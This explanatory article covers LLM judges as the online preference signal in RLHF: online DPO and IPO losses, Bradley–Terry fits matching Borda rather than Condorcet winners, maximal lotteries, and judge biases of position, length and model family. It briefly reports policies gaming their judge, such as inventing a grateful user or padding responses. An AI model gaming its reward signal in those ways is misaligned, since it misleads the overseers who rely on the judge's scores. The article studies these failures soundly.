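# LLM judges as the online preference signal in RLHF, and whether they represent the population they stand for

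## Preference labels, target populations and Condorcet winners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It is one of the main steps in turning a model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions. At first the judgements came from people. Increasingly they come from an LLM judge, a second large language model that receives a prompt and two responses and picks one. Developers can run the judge during training, so that its picks steer the model in place of people's. The judge stands in for a target population, the group whose preferences the finished model should reflect, such as the users of a product or the adults of a country. Whether a judge represents its target population is partly a question about machine learning and partly one about voting, so the vocabulary comes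 from both fields.

### RLHF in outline

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text and little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. A model of the same size that had gone through RLHF and related training gave a two-sentence answer.

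*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI carried out the three steps of classic RLHF with about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, so that its responses scored higher, with a penalty for straying far from the fine-tuned version. The score only approximates what people prefer, and without the penalty the model tends to find responses that score well but that people dislike. The contractors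 preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The second step uses preference labels, each of which records that somebody preferred one response to another for a given prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to 21 language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, perhaps for its accuracy, its caution or just its length, but the one-bit label doesn't record the reason.

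To get from bits to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 per cent. Training finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Because the formula gives each response a single score for everybody, it treats disagreement between two labellers as random scatter around a quality they both perceive. That is reasonable for a question about the South African president, but much less so for one about abortion or euthanasia.

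### Old labels and fresh ones

In offline training, developers collect all their labels before training starts and keep the set fixed. This is easy to organise, and methods such as Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on labelled pairs, need no reward model. However, the responses in the set usually come from another model or an early version of the policy. As the policy changes, its own responses become less like the ones that people labelled.

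In online training, the labels arrive as the policy learns. The current policy writes two responses, a labeller picks one, the policy shifts slightly towards that choice, and the cycle repeats. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds the term on-policy for methods in which the model being trained also produces the responses. Here, an online preference signal means fresh labels on the current policy's own responses. Classic RLHF only partly meets this definition, because its reward model scores fresh responses but was trained on older ones.

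*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares offline and online training of a small model on text summarisation. The offline version, trained on a fixed set of human labels, improved at first and then got sharply worse at around step 3,500. The online version, with a larger language model as the labeller, kept improving. When human raters compared the best version of each, they preferred the online summaries 64 per cent of the time and the offline ones 8 per cent, with ties for the rest. The two versions differed in both the freshness of the labels and who provided them, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to freshness. Still, the offline version's decline is what one would expect from a policy that has drifted away from its data.

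### Why the labeller is so often a model

Guo and colleagues used batches of 128 and plotted their runs out to 12,000 steps, which requires roughly 1.5 million fresh pairs. Someone must compare the pairs in each batch before the next update. They call human labelling under these conditions prohibitively expensive, and published prices support that. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label. In the 2026 revision of his book, Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label at less than a cent. At Lambert's rates, 1.5 million labels would cost at least $1.5 million from people and under $15,000 from an LLM judge. Time may be a harder limit than money, because a training run cannot sensibly stop at every step while a few hundred people read the responses.

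The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A language model used a written principle to compare two responses, and its choices replaced human labels in the training data. Results since then have been good enough that Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first. He also reports that companies still regard human data as a major advantage and that AI feedback has not fully replaced it.

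His rule of thumb is that human data is high-noise and low-bias, and AI data the reverse. Noise is random, so labellers' mistakes roughly cancel over thousands of labels, but bias persists however many labels are collected. If a judge favours long answers, buying more of its labels only gives a more precise estimate of its biased preferences. A judge's low price therefore doesn't help with the error it is most likely to make. In Liu and colleagues' terms, AI feedback replaces the probability that a human prefers A to B with the probability that the AI does, so how well it substitutes for human feedback depends on how close the two probabilities are.

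### What a population prefers

The first of those probabilities is the population preference, P(A over B). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly drawn member of the target population prefers response A to response B, which is the share of that population that prefers A. Social choice is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

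If P(A over B) is 0.6, six people in ten prefer A. This does not mean that A is probably the correct answer, or that anyone feels strongly about it. The probability can be 0.5 both when people can hardly tell two responses apart and when they are evenly split, with each half strongly preferring a different response. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases.

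The share also depends on who is asked. In the OpenAI project, two contractors agreed on 73 per cent of comparisons. If every pair of responses had divided the contractors in the same proportion, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, so even a small, screened group had real minorities in it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Contractors who had labelled none of the training data liked the results about as much as those who had. But the new contractors came from the same vendors, so the test is better evidence about other contractors than about the public.

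With only two responses on the table, P(A over B) settles what the majority wants. With more, one needs a rule. The oldest candidate comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on voting in 1785, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states it compactly. A response y* is a Condorcet winner if

P(y* over y) > 1/2 for every other candidate y.

A Condorcet winner is a response that wins a head-to-head vote against every other response on the list. It need not be many people's favourite. Suppose three people out of seven rank three responses A, C, B, another three rank them B, C, A, and the last person puts C first. C beats both A and B by four votes to three, although only one person in seven would have picked it from the full list. C would no longer be the Condorcet winner if a new response that beats it were added to the list.

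### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how easily training can miss a Condorcet winner. Five voters rank three colours from best to worst. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Each cell below gives the number of voters who prefer the row's colour to the column's.

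| | over red | over green | over blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the first choice of a majority.

The last column gives each colour's Borda score, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. A colour gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third, which equals the sum of the pairwise votes along its row. Red scores seven, from two first places and three second places. Blue scores six, from three first places and two last places. Red therefore wins on Borda score, although it loses the direct vote against blue.

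This matters for RLHF because reward models behave like Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues set out the proof that, with unlimited labels and a score free to take any value for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by Borda score. For the five voters, with all three pairs compared equally often, the best-fitting scores imply that red beats blue about 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent. This happens because all five voters prefer red to green, which raises red's score, and the same score is used to compare red with blue. The reward would push a real policy towards red, but the penalty for moving away from its starting point would stop it from going all the way.

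Green never wins, since every voter ranks it below red, but it can change whether red or blue wins. Without green, blue beats red by three to two under any counting method. How often green is sampled also matters. If a response's Borda score is its average success against a randomly sampled rival, with a draw against itself counting as half a win, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the samples. This happens even though no voter has changed their opinion of red or blue. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the related problem of clones, where adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins. This problem is relevant to RLHF because language models often write near-identical responses.

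One can make a decent case that red, not blue, is the right answer. Nobody ranks red last, whereas two people in five rank blue last, and Borda's defenders value this breadth of acceptance. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard a method that overrides a clear majority as a failure. The disagreement is about values, and no experiment will resolve it. Both camps can still use a Condorcet winner to check a judge, because the majority prefers it in every pair that includes it. A judge meant to report what most of these people prefer should pick blue over red and blue over green, whatever one thinks a policy should do with that information.

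### When majorities go in a circle

Some populations have no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard illustration with three voters. Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red, so every colour loses one vote by two to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Borda scores don't pick a winner either, since all three colours get three points.

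A policy that always answered red would lose two votes to one against a policy that always answered green, and every other fixed answer also loses to some alternative. A policy can avoid this by randomising its answers. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that, on average, wins at least as often as it loses against any other distribution, when one response is drawn from each and a random member of the population chooses between them. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a probability of one third. Where there is a Condorcet winner, it puts all the probability on that response, so for the five voters it returns blue. Some training methods target the maximal lottery directly, including Online IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation on pairs sampled from the current policy).

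This arithmetic starts from people's votes, but in a training run with a judge, nobody casts them. If a judge replaced the five colour voters and ranked red first, blue second and green last, it would agree with the majority on two of the three pairs, but the pair it got wrong decides the winner. Its labels would never contradict one another, so a developer who saw only those labels could not tell that the judge votes differently from the people it replaced.

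## Running an LLM judge inside the training loop

Online AI Feedback, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2024, is the simplest way to train a policy on a judge's picks. Later recipes mostly keep its outline and change the parts. In the original experiments the policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, which had already learned to imitate good answers, and the judge was the largest version. A training step goes like this:

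1. Draw a prompt from a fixed set, for example a Reddit post that needs a summary.
2. Sample two responses to it from the policy as it stands at that moment.
3. Give the judge the prompt and both responses, and record which one it picks.
4. Adjust the policy so that the picked response becomes more probable relative to the other, and go back to the start.

The policy's behaviour had visibly changed after about 2,000 steps, by which point the judge had compared some 256,000 pairs.

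### The online DPO loss

The fourth step needs a formula that turns a pick into an adjustment. With DPO, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the judge picked, and y_l is the one it rejected. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to response y. π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training stage, and β, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to that copy. σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and E is an average over prompts and over pairs the current policy just produced.

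The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry formula, but it replaces the reward model's score, r(A), with β times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. At the start, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both scores are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training then doubles the probability of the picked response and halves that of the other, the difference in scores becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. σ rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63.

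Offline DPO uses the same expression on pairs from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the policy affects the loss through both the probabilities it assigns and the responses it writes. The update ignores the second effect and treats the pairs and labels as given. Winata and colleagues show this by writing the source of the pairs as a separate snapshot of the policy. Training therefore doesn't require differentiating through the judge, so any model that returns an answer can serve. The loop also works with other losses, such as the squared error in Online IPO, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

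### How much of the gain comes from the judge

Human raters preferred online to offline DPO on all three tasks Guo and colleagues tried. The online version won by 64 to 8 per cent on summaries, 59 to 20 on helpfulness and 60 to 4 on harmlessness, with ties making up the rest. When raters saw four summaries side by side, they chose the one from online DPO 58 per cent of the time, offline DPO 7 per cent, classic RLHF 6 per cent, and RLHF with a reward model trained on AI labels 3 per cent. The online policy wrote longer summaries, which people often favour, but it still scored higher among summaries of similar length.

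Guo and colleagues also repeated the summarisation runs with smaller judges, which helps separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of a capable labeller. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the online policy won, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro.

| Size of judge | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against classic RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small (same as policy) | 82 | 36 | 50 |
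| Small | 87 | 47 | 64 |
| Large | 95 | 82 | 87 |

With a judge no larger than the policy being trained, fresh AI labels produced a worse policy than old human labels did. Human raters saw a smaller gap, scoring the two policies 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. So fresh labels alone do not produce the headline result, which depends heavily on the large judge. Fresh labels do seem to matter when the labeller is good. When Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a reward model trained on AI labels for older responses, the resulting policy won less than 30 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained directly on the judge's labels.

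*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* is more sceptical, attributing almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning on AI feedback to developers using a weaker model to write the example answers than to judge. On that view, much of what looks like learning from preferences is the policy learning indirectly from a stronger model. The last row of the table fits this claim well, but the first row counts against its strongest version, since a judge of the policy's own size still improved the policy.

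### Pairs or scores

A judge can score each response alone, say from 1 to 10, and the training code can then compare the scores. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this format against pairwise picks on the same human-labelled pairs, using ten judges and three tasks. They left out two judge-task combinations in which Llama models gave too many invalid answers. In all 28 remaining combinations, the scores agreed with the human labels more often than the pairwise picks did. The average lead was about 6 percentage points on summaries, 3.5 on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement for scores and then for pairwise picks.

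| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79 / 73 | 74 / 68 | 82 / 60 |
| GPT-4 | 76 / 73 | 74 / 74 | 79 / 56 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75 / 71 | 73 / 71 | 74 / 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 70 / 65 | 68 / 67 | 70 / 64 |

He et al. suggest that a prompt with two responses is harder to process because it is longer. This may be right, but GPT-4's 56 per cent on harmlessness is close enough to chance that a fault in the prompt is also possible. They also don't explain how they counted pairs with equal scores, which a ten-point scale is bound to produce. If they left these out, scoring was tested on an easier set of pairs.

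The training method Direct Advantage Regression samples four responses to a prompt, has the judge score each one, and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, giving more weight to those that scored above average. With GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator, a policy trained this way beat its starting model in 98 per cent of comparisons on summaries, 93 per cent on helpfulness and 86 per cent on harmlessness. Online DPO on pairwise picks reached 78, 90 and 84 per cent. The methods that learned from scores also needed three to five times fewer labels.

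It is less clear that the detail in the scores explains these results. RLOO, a more conventional reinforcement learning method, used the same scores and reached 80, 88 and 85, about level with online DPO. Direct Advantage Regression itself discards most of the detail, in effect sorting responses into good and bad. At the published settings, the weight on a response is roughly exp(20A), capped at 20, where A is the response's distance above average in standard deviations. A response reaches the cap at only 0.15 standard deviations above average, while one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05.

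Another experiment also favoured pairwise comparisons. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with the larger Qwen3-32B as judge and varied only how the judge produced rewards. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy scored 49.1 before training. After training, it scored 48.4 when the judge marked each response separately, 49.4 when the judge ranked all responses at once and 51.6 with pairwise comparisons, so separate marks didn't help. The order was the same for an 8-billion-parameter policy, though the gaps were only a point or two. But on the first turn of another benchmark, MT-Bench, separate marks beat pairwise comparisons for both policies.

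The two results are compatible if each format suits different pairs of responses. He et al. measured agreement on existing datasets, where one response is often plainly better. In training, all the responses come from one policy and tend to be alike, so a judge that scores them separately may give every one an 8, while a direct comparison can still distinguish them.

Pairwise comparisons also have an advantage for representing a population, because they can express a majority cycle like the one among Ana, Bob and Carla, whereas separate scores always produce a consistent ranking. However, a pairwise judge's cycles may only be inconsistency. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that they are and delete the verdicts that cause them. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 52.9, but it would also remove a genuine majority cycle.

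### Verdicts, probabilities and reasoning

He et al. let the judge write up to 256 tokens (word-like pieces of text) and searched the text for an answer. Guo et al. instead ended the prompt just before the answer and read the probabilities that the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one. This is fast and cannot produce an unreadable answer. It also distinguishes a 51 per cent preference from a 99 per cent one, but online DPO discards the difference because its loss uses only which response won and which lost.

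When a judge gives response A a score of 0.6, the score reflects the judge's uncertainty about its own answer, because the prompt asks which response is better. Nothing in the procedure supports reading it as an estimate that 60 per cent of people prefer A. A judge can be almost certain of its answer even when the public is evenly split.

A judge that outputs a single token also can't write out its reasoning before it decides. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, the judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, scores each one, and then ranks them. This should help most when quality is hard to see at a glance, as in a long proof or program, but the judge has to generate a page of text for every pair.

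Developers can also improve a judge's written reasons, as well as its verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two judges with 7 billion parameters, one trained only on whether its verdicts were right and the other with help from people's written feedback. After 100 steps of training a policy with each judge, four larger language models evaluated the results and favoured the policy from the second judge by an average margin of about 13 per cent. That policy's responses were also shorter, so length does not explain the preference. However, the four evaluators may share tastes that people don't have.

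### Whose preferences the prompt describes

The prompts in Online AI Feedback give the judge the role of an expert rater. The summary prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The helpfulness prompt sets the standard as the kind of help a friend or a subject expert would give. Neither prompt mentions a population, so the judge applies the standards of an unspecified expert, and its own training determines those standards.

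Changing the judge's prompt changes the policy it trains. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to favour helpful and short responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and a "very short" version brought it down to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 with the first prompt and 3.26 with the second, still above the starting model's 3.19. They propose that developers could adapt to regional and cultural differences in the same way, by editing a prompt instead of collecting new labels. Length is a weak test of that idea because any competent judge can tell which of two responses is shorter, but to apply the preferences of Kenyan adults it would have to know what those preferences are.

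Changing the judge's prompt can also fix faults, once somebody has noticed them. In early runs, the policy learned to continue the conversation by adding an imaginary user who thanked it for being helpful. The researchers added a sentence telling the judge to treat such responses as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped. They could spot this fault by reading a few outputs, but a slight bias towards one group's idea of a balanced answer would be much harder to see.

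Small changes in the wording of the judge's prompt also affect the labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge four different prompts, and its accuracy on a benchmark of known preferences ranged from 77 to 86 per cent. The more accurate prompts allowed fewer ties and produced more contradictory verdicts. With ordinary pairwise rewards, the least accurate prompt led to the highest Arena-Hard score, 51.6 against 50.2 to 51.2 for the others. These differences are within the noise, but they don't suggest that the most accurate prompt trains the best policy.

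### Order, ties and length

LLM judges' choices depend partly on the order in which they see the responses. In tests by He and colleagues, pairwise judges agreed with people on average 63 per cent of the time when the human favourite came first and 69 per cent when it came second. Some gaps were much larger. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with people on 28 per cent of summary pairs in one order and 94 per cent in the other. Unless many of its answers were unreadable, it must have picked the second summary in both orders for at least 66 per cent of the pairs. Qwen2-7B favoured the first summary on the same task, so no single correction suits every judge.

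Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much these biases shrink with better judges. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading response pairs. Swapping the two responses changed 32 per cent of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.96. But the newest MiniMax release had the highest flip rate of the four, so an upgrade doesn't guarantee a more consistent judge. To measure verbosity bias, Yang and colleagues padded responses with a fixed, innocuous piece of text. The bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

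The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, which doubles the number of calls. Guo and colleagues average the two probabilities. If the judge gives response A a 0.7 chance of being the better response when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, A averages 0.55 and wins. If the judge gives only verdicts and the two disagree, the result is a tie, and the developer has to decide how to handle it.

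Dropping tied pairs is simple, but the policy then learns nothing about cases where the judge finds no difference. The alternative is to pick a winner at random. Over many such pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when both responses have the same score, so random labels push the two back towards their original relative odds. That is reasonable if people are indifferent or evenly split. Pairwise reward schemes can record a tie directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count it as neither a win nor a loss, and about 8 per cent of comparisons in their benchmark tests were ties.

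Position bias is probably less harmful than verbosity bias in an online loop. Both responses are independent samples from the same policy, so neither position holds longer or more cautious answers on average. A judge that always picked the second response would waste the training run but would not push the policy in any consistent direction. Verbosity bias consistently favours longer responses, and averaging over both orders does not remove it. In experiments by He and colleagues, online DPO on helpfulness produced responses of about 650 characters, compared with 275 for offline DPO. Some of the extra text may be useful, but a judge biased towards length cannot reliably measure how much.

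### The judge's own family

Most of these experiments use a judge from the policy's own model family, such as PaLM 2 judging PaLM 2 or Qwen judging Qwen. This is convenient because a laboratory already has its own larger models and full access to their probabilities. A developer can also use the policy as its own judge. Guo and colleagues consider this promising because comparing two answers is a different and easier task than writing one. However, the judge is then the same size as the policy, and their results show how much a larger judge helps.

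The argument for an outside judge is that two models built from similar data by the same company may have the same blind spots, in which case the judge will approve the mistakes the policy is most likely to make. Guo and colleagues switched to Gemini Pro for evaluation to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy for having fitted its judge. They did not test this precaution in training, where they varied the judge's size but never its family. An outside judge is also not necessarily independent, and using a panel of judges from different families does not remove the problem. In tests by Yang and colleagues, such panels still did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent.

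### Recent models trained with pairwise judges

NVIDIA provides the clearest confirmation that developers use LLM judges this way in production. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company's own report on an open model, describes RLHF with a generative reward model, NVIDIA's term for a language model that judges in writing. The judge combines individual scoring with pairwise comparison, giving each response in a pair a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. Comparing every response with every other soon takes a lot of compute, since 16 responses make 120 pairs. The Nano team instead used a number of comparisons proportional to the number of responses, while still linking all the responses directly or through others. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) went back to comparing all pairs to get a better signal.

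*Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a judge from an outside model family, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained further through HelpSteer3, a project built on human preference labels. Unlike the PaLM 2 judge of 2024, which relied only on a prompt, NVIDIA's judge has learned from particular annotators. Whether it represents anyone else depends partly on who those annotators were.

The evidence for other companies is thinner. Liu, Zhang and colleagues name Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as another model aligned with pairwise comparisons, but their account is second-hand. *Ministral 3* (2026) confirms that Mistral AI used online DPO as a final stage to improve conversation in a family of small models. The policy's private reasoning is removed before a reward model labels the answers. This is online preference training, but it's not clear that the reward model is an LLM judge.

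NVIDIA's models also aren't trained with the DPO loss. They generate a group of responses to each prompt, and the training process turns the judge's comparisons into one reward per response. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of comparisons that a response wins within its group. This is a Borda score with the sampled responses as candidates. So even if a pairwise judge picked the majority's choice in every comparison, the reward might still favour red over blue, as the Borda score did for the five voters.

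Length was also a problem for Nemotron 3 Nano, whose responses grew rapidly during training with the basic reward. The team added an adjustment that favours shorter responses within each group, plus a bonus for brevity that only good responses can receive. These repairs are sensible, but they mean the final reward combines the judge's preferences with NVIDIA's own decision about how much to reward brevity.

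## How judge labels become a policy, and what a wrong judge does to it

Two developers can train different policies on identical labels, because the rule that turns labels into updates also determines how conflicting preferences combine. Among the five colour voters, blue is the Condorcet winner and red is the Borda winner. Training can favour either colour, depending on the method and on how many people label each pair.

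### How a reward model arrives at Borda scores

While a reward model trains, red's score rises if the Bradley–Terry formula predicts fewer wins for red than the labels contain, and falls if it predicts more. It settles when the two agree on average. Halpern and colleagues get this condition by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. For every response y,

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y over z).

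The right-hand side is y's Borda score. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y. So a response with a higher Borda score must get a higher reward.

Red wins 40 per cent of votes against blue and 100 per cent against green, an average of 70 per cent. The fitted model gives red 58 per cent against blue and 82 per cent against green. These also average 70 per cent, but the first is 18 points too high and the second 18 points too low.

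### One label per pair

Reward models can pass over a Condorcet winner, so it is puzzling that RLHF works as well as it does. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, which assumes that exactly one person labels each pair because a second labeller would double the cost. The recorded preference share for each pair is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of rivals it beat. A Condorcet winner beat all of its rivals and every other response lost at least once, so the reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first.

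The proof is sound, but it concerns the winner among the labels collected, which may not be the population's. Suppose a different, randomly chosen voter from the colour example labels each pair. Red is certain to beat green, while blue has a 60 per cent chance of beating each of the others. The labels then make red the Condorcet winner 40 per cent of the time and blue, the population's winner, only 36 per cent. They form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent. If one voter labels all three pairs instead, that voter's favourite wins, which is blue 60 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour here "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets.

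An LLM judge fits their assumption better than people do. If it always gives the same verdict on a pair, a thousand labels on that pair record only one binary preference. A reward model trained equally on all pairs will then rank the judge's Condorcet winner first, if the judge has one.

When several people label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the response most of them preferred as the label. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Blue wins two, red one and green none. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majorities. The same reasoning applies to NVIDIA's reward, which is the share of comparisons a response wins within its group. If the judge always chose the response the majority prefers, blue would beat every red and green response in any group.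 Red can come first only if the judge's labels vary as the voters' would and the group contains enough green responses.

Majority labels have a cost, though. They make a 51–49 split look exactly like a 99–1 split.

### Training a policy against itself

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't use scores. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the prompt, a random member of the population picks the better answer, and each player tries to win as often as possible. Each player is also penalized for moving away from the frozen copy, π_ref. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The rules are the same for both players, so they end up with the same policy, and a single policy can learn it by playing against itself.

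Without the penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) states this equivalence for a game in which A's payoff against B is P(A over B) − 1/2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove it for Nash learning and extend it to cases where people are indifferent, as long as those people choose at random.

The researchers also tried both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The only prompt asked for a favourite colour, and each of 2,048 synthetic labels recorded which of two random colours a randomly drawn voter preferred. For the five voters, classic RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, while a self-play method trained it to answer blue. When the researchers removed green, both methods trained the model to answer blue. For Ana, Bob and Carla, whose majority preferences form a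 cycle, the model trained with self-play gave each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with RLHF answered green, which only luck in training had favoured.

Each pair of colours received several hundred labels, so the Borda result applied, not the one-label result. The experiment confirms the mathematics in a setting with one-word answers and known votes. It provides little evidence of how closely a full training run on long responses would approach the equilibrium.

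### The axioms behind maximal lotteries

The case for this target rests largely on a theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. It uses two axioms:

- Population-consistency: if two separate electorates would each accept a given lottery, the combined electorate must accept it too.
- Composition-consistency: adding near-copies of an option must not change the probability of any other option, and the copies must share the original's probability in the proportions they would get if people voted on the copies alone.

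Maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) restates the theorem for a finite number of voters and lists its background conditions. The rule must return at least one lottery, and if it returns two, it must also return every mixture of them. Duplicating the whole electorate must not change the result. If a lone voter prefers x to y, the rule must not return only y. A large enough group must be able to outweigh a small one, and whenever several lotteries tie, it must be possible to break the tie by adding a single voter.

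The theorem also requires infinitely many possible options. A language model with a length limit has an enormous but finite set of responses, and Brandl and Brandt show that exact uniqueness can fail for finite sets. Even then, rules that meet the axioms return approximately maximal lotteries.

The rule has to be random, because no rule that only names winners can satisfy population-consistency together with even a weaker version of the axiom about copies. Randomness also helps avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship can satisfy two modest conditions if collective preferences must also be transitive, meaning free of cycles. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) drops the transitivity requirement, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite it for the result that maximal lotteries are then the only probabilistic rule that meets Arrow's main conditions.

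These axioms affect how much influence minorities have. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and returns their favourite, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. It would answer blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, whereas the maximal lottery never answers red. Xiao and colleagues argue that a policy which produces only the majority's choice ignores everyone else, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes training for proportional outcomes instead. If the 40 per cent who prefer red should sometimes get their preferred answer, that is a reason to give up composition-consistency.

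The lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections have one. But in one set of simulations with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98 per cent with three options to 59 per cent with fifty. A language model can write far more than fifty responses to a prompt, so cycles could be more common than in elections.

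### Online IPO

Online IPO reaches the same equilibrium with a simple loss. As in online DPO, the current policy writes two responses and a labeller picks one. Training then reduces

L(θ) = E[ ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ) )² ].

The first two terms give the picked response's lead, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the picked response, y_w, than that of the rejected one, y_l. The loss pushes this lead towards 1/(2τ), where τ controls how strongly the policy stays close to the frozen copy. At τ = 0.01, the target is 50.

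When labellers disagree, some labels push A's lead towards +50 and others towards −50. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if a share p of labels favour A, its lead settles at 50 × (2p − 1). In general, it settles at (p − 1/2)/τ. With DPO, the lead would settle at log(p/(1 − p))/β, which grows without limit as the labels approach unanimity. Part of the original argument for IPO was that DPO can drive a policy to a single answer in this way.

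Calandriello and colleagues show that Online IPO's average update is identical to the self-play update in the regularised Nash game. To find where it stops, hold the opponent fixed at π and look for the best reply μ. The best reply maximises

Σ μ(y) P(y over π) − τ Σ μ(y) log(μ(y) / π_ref(y)),

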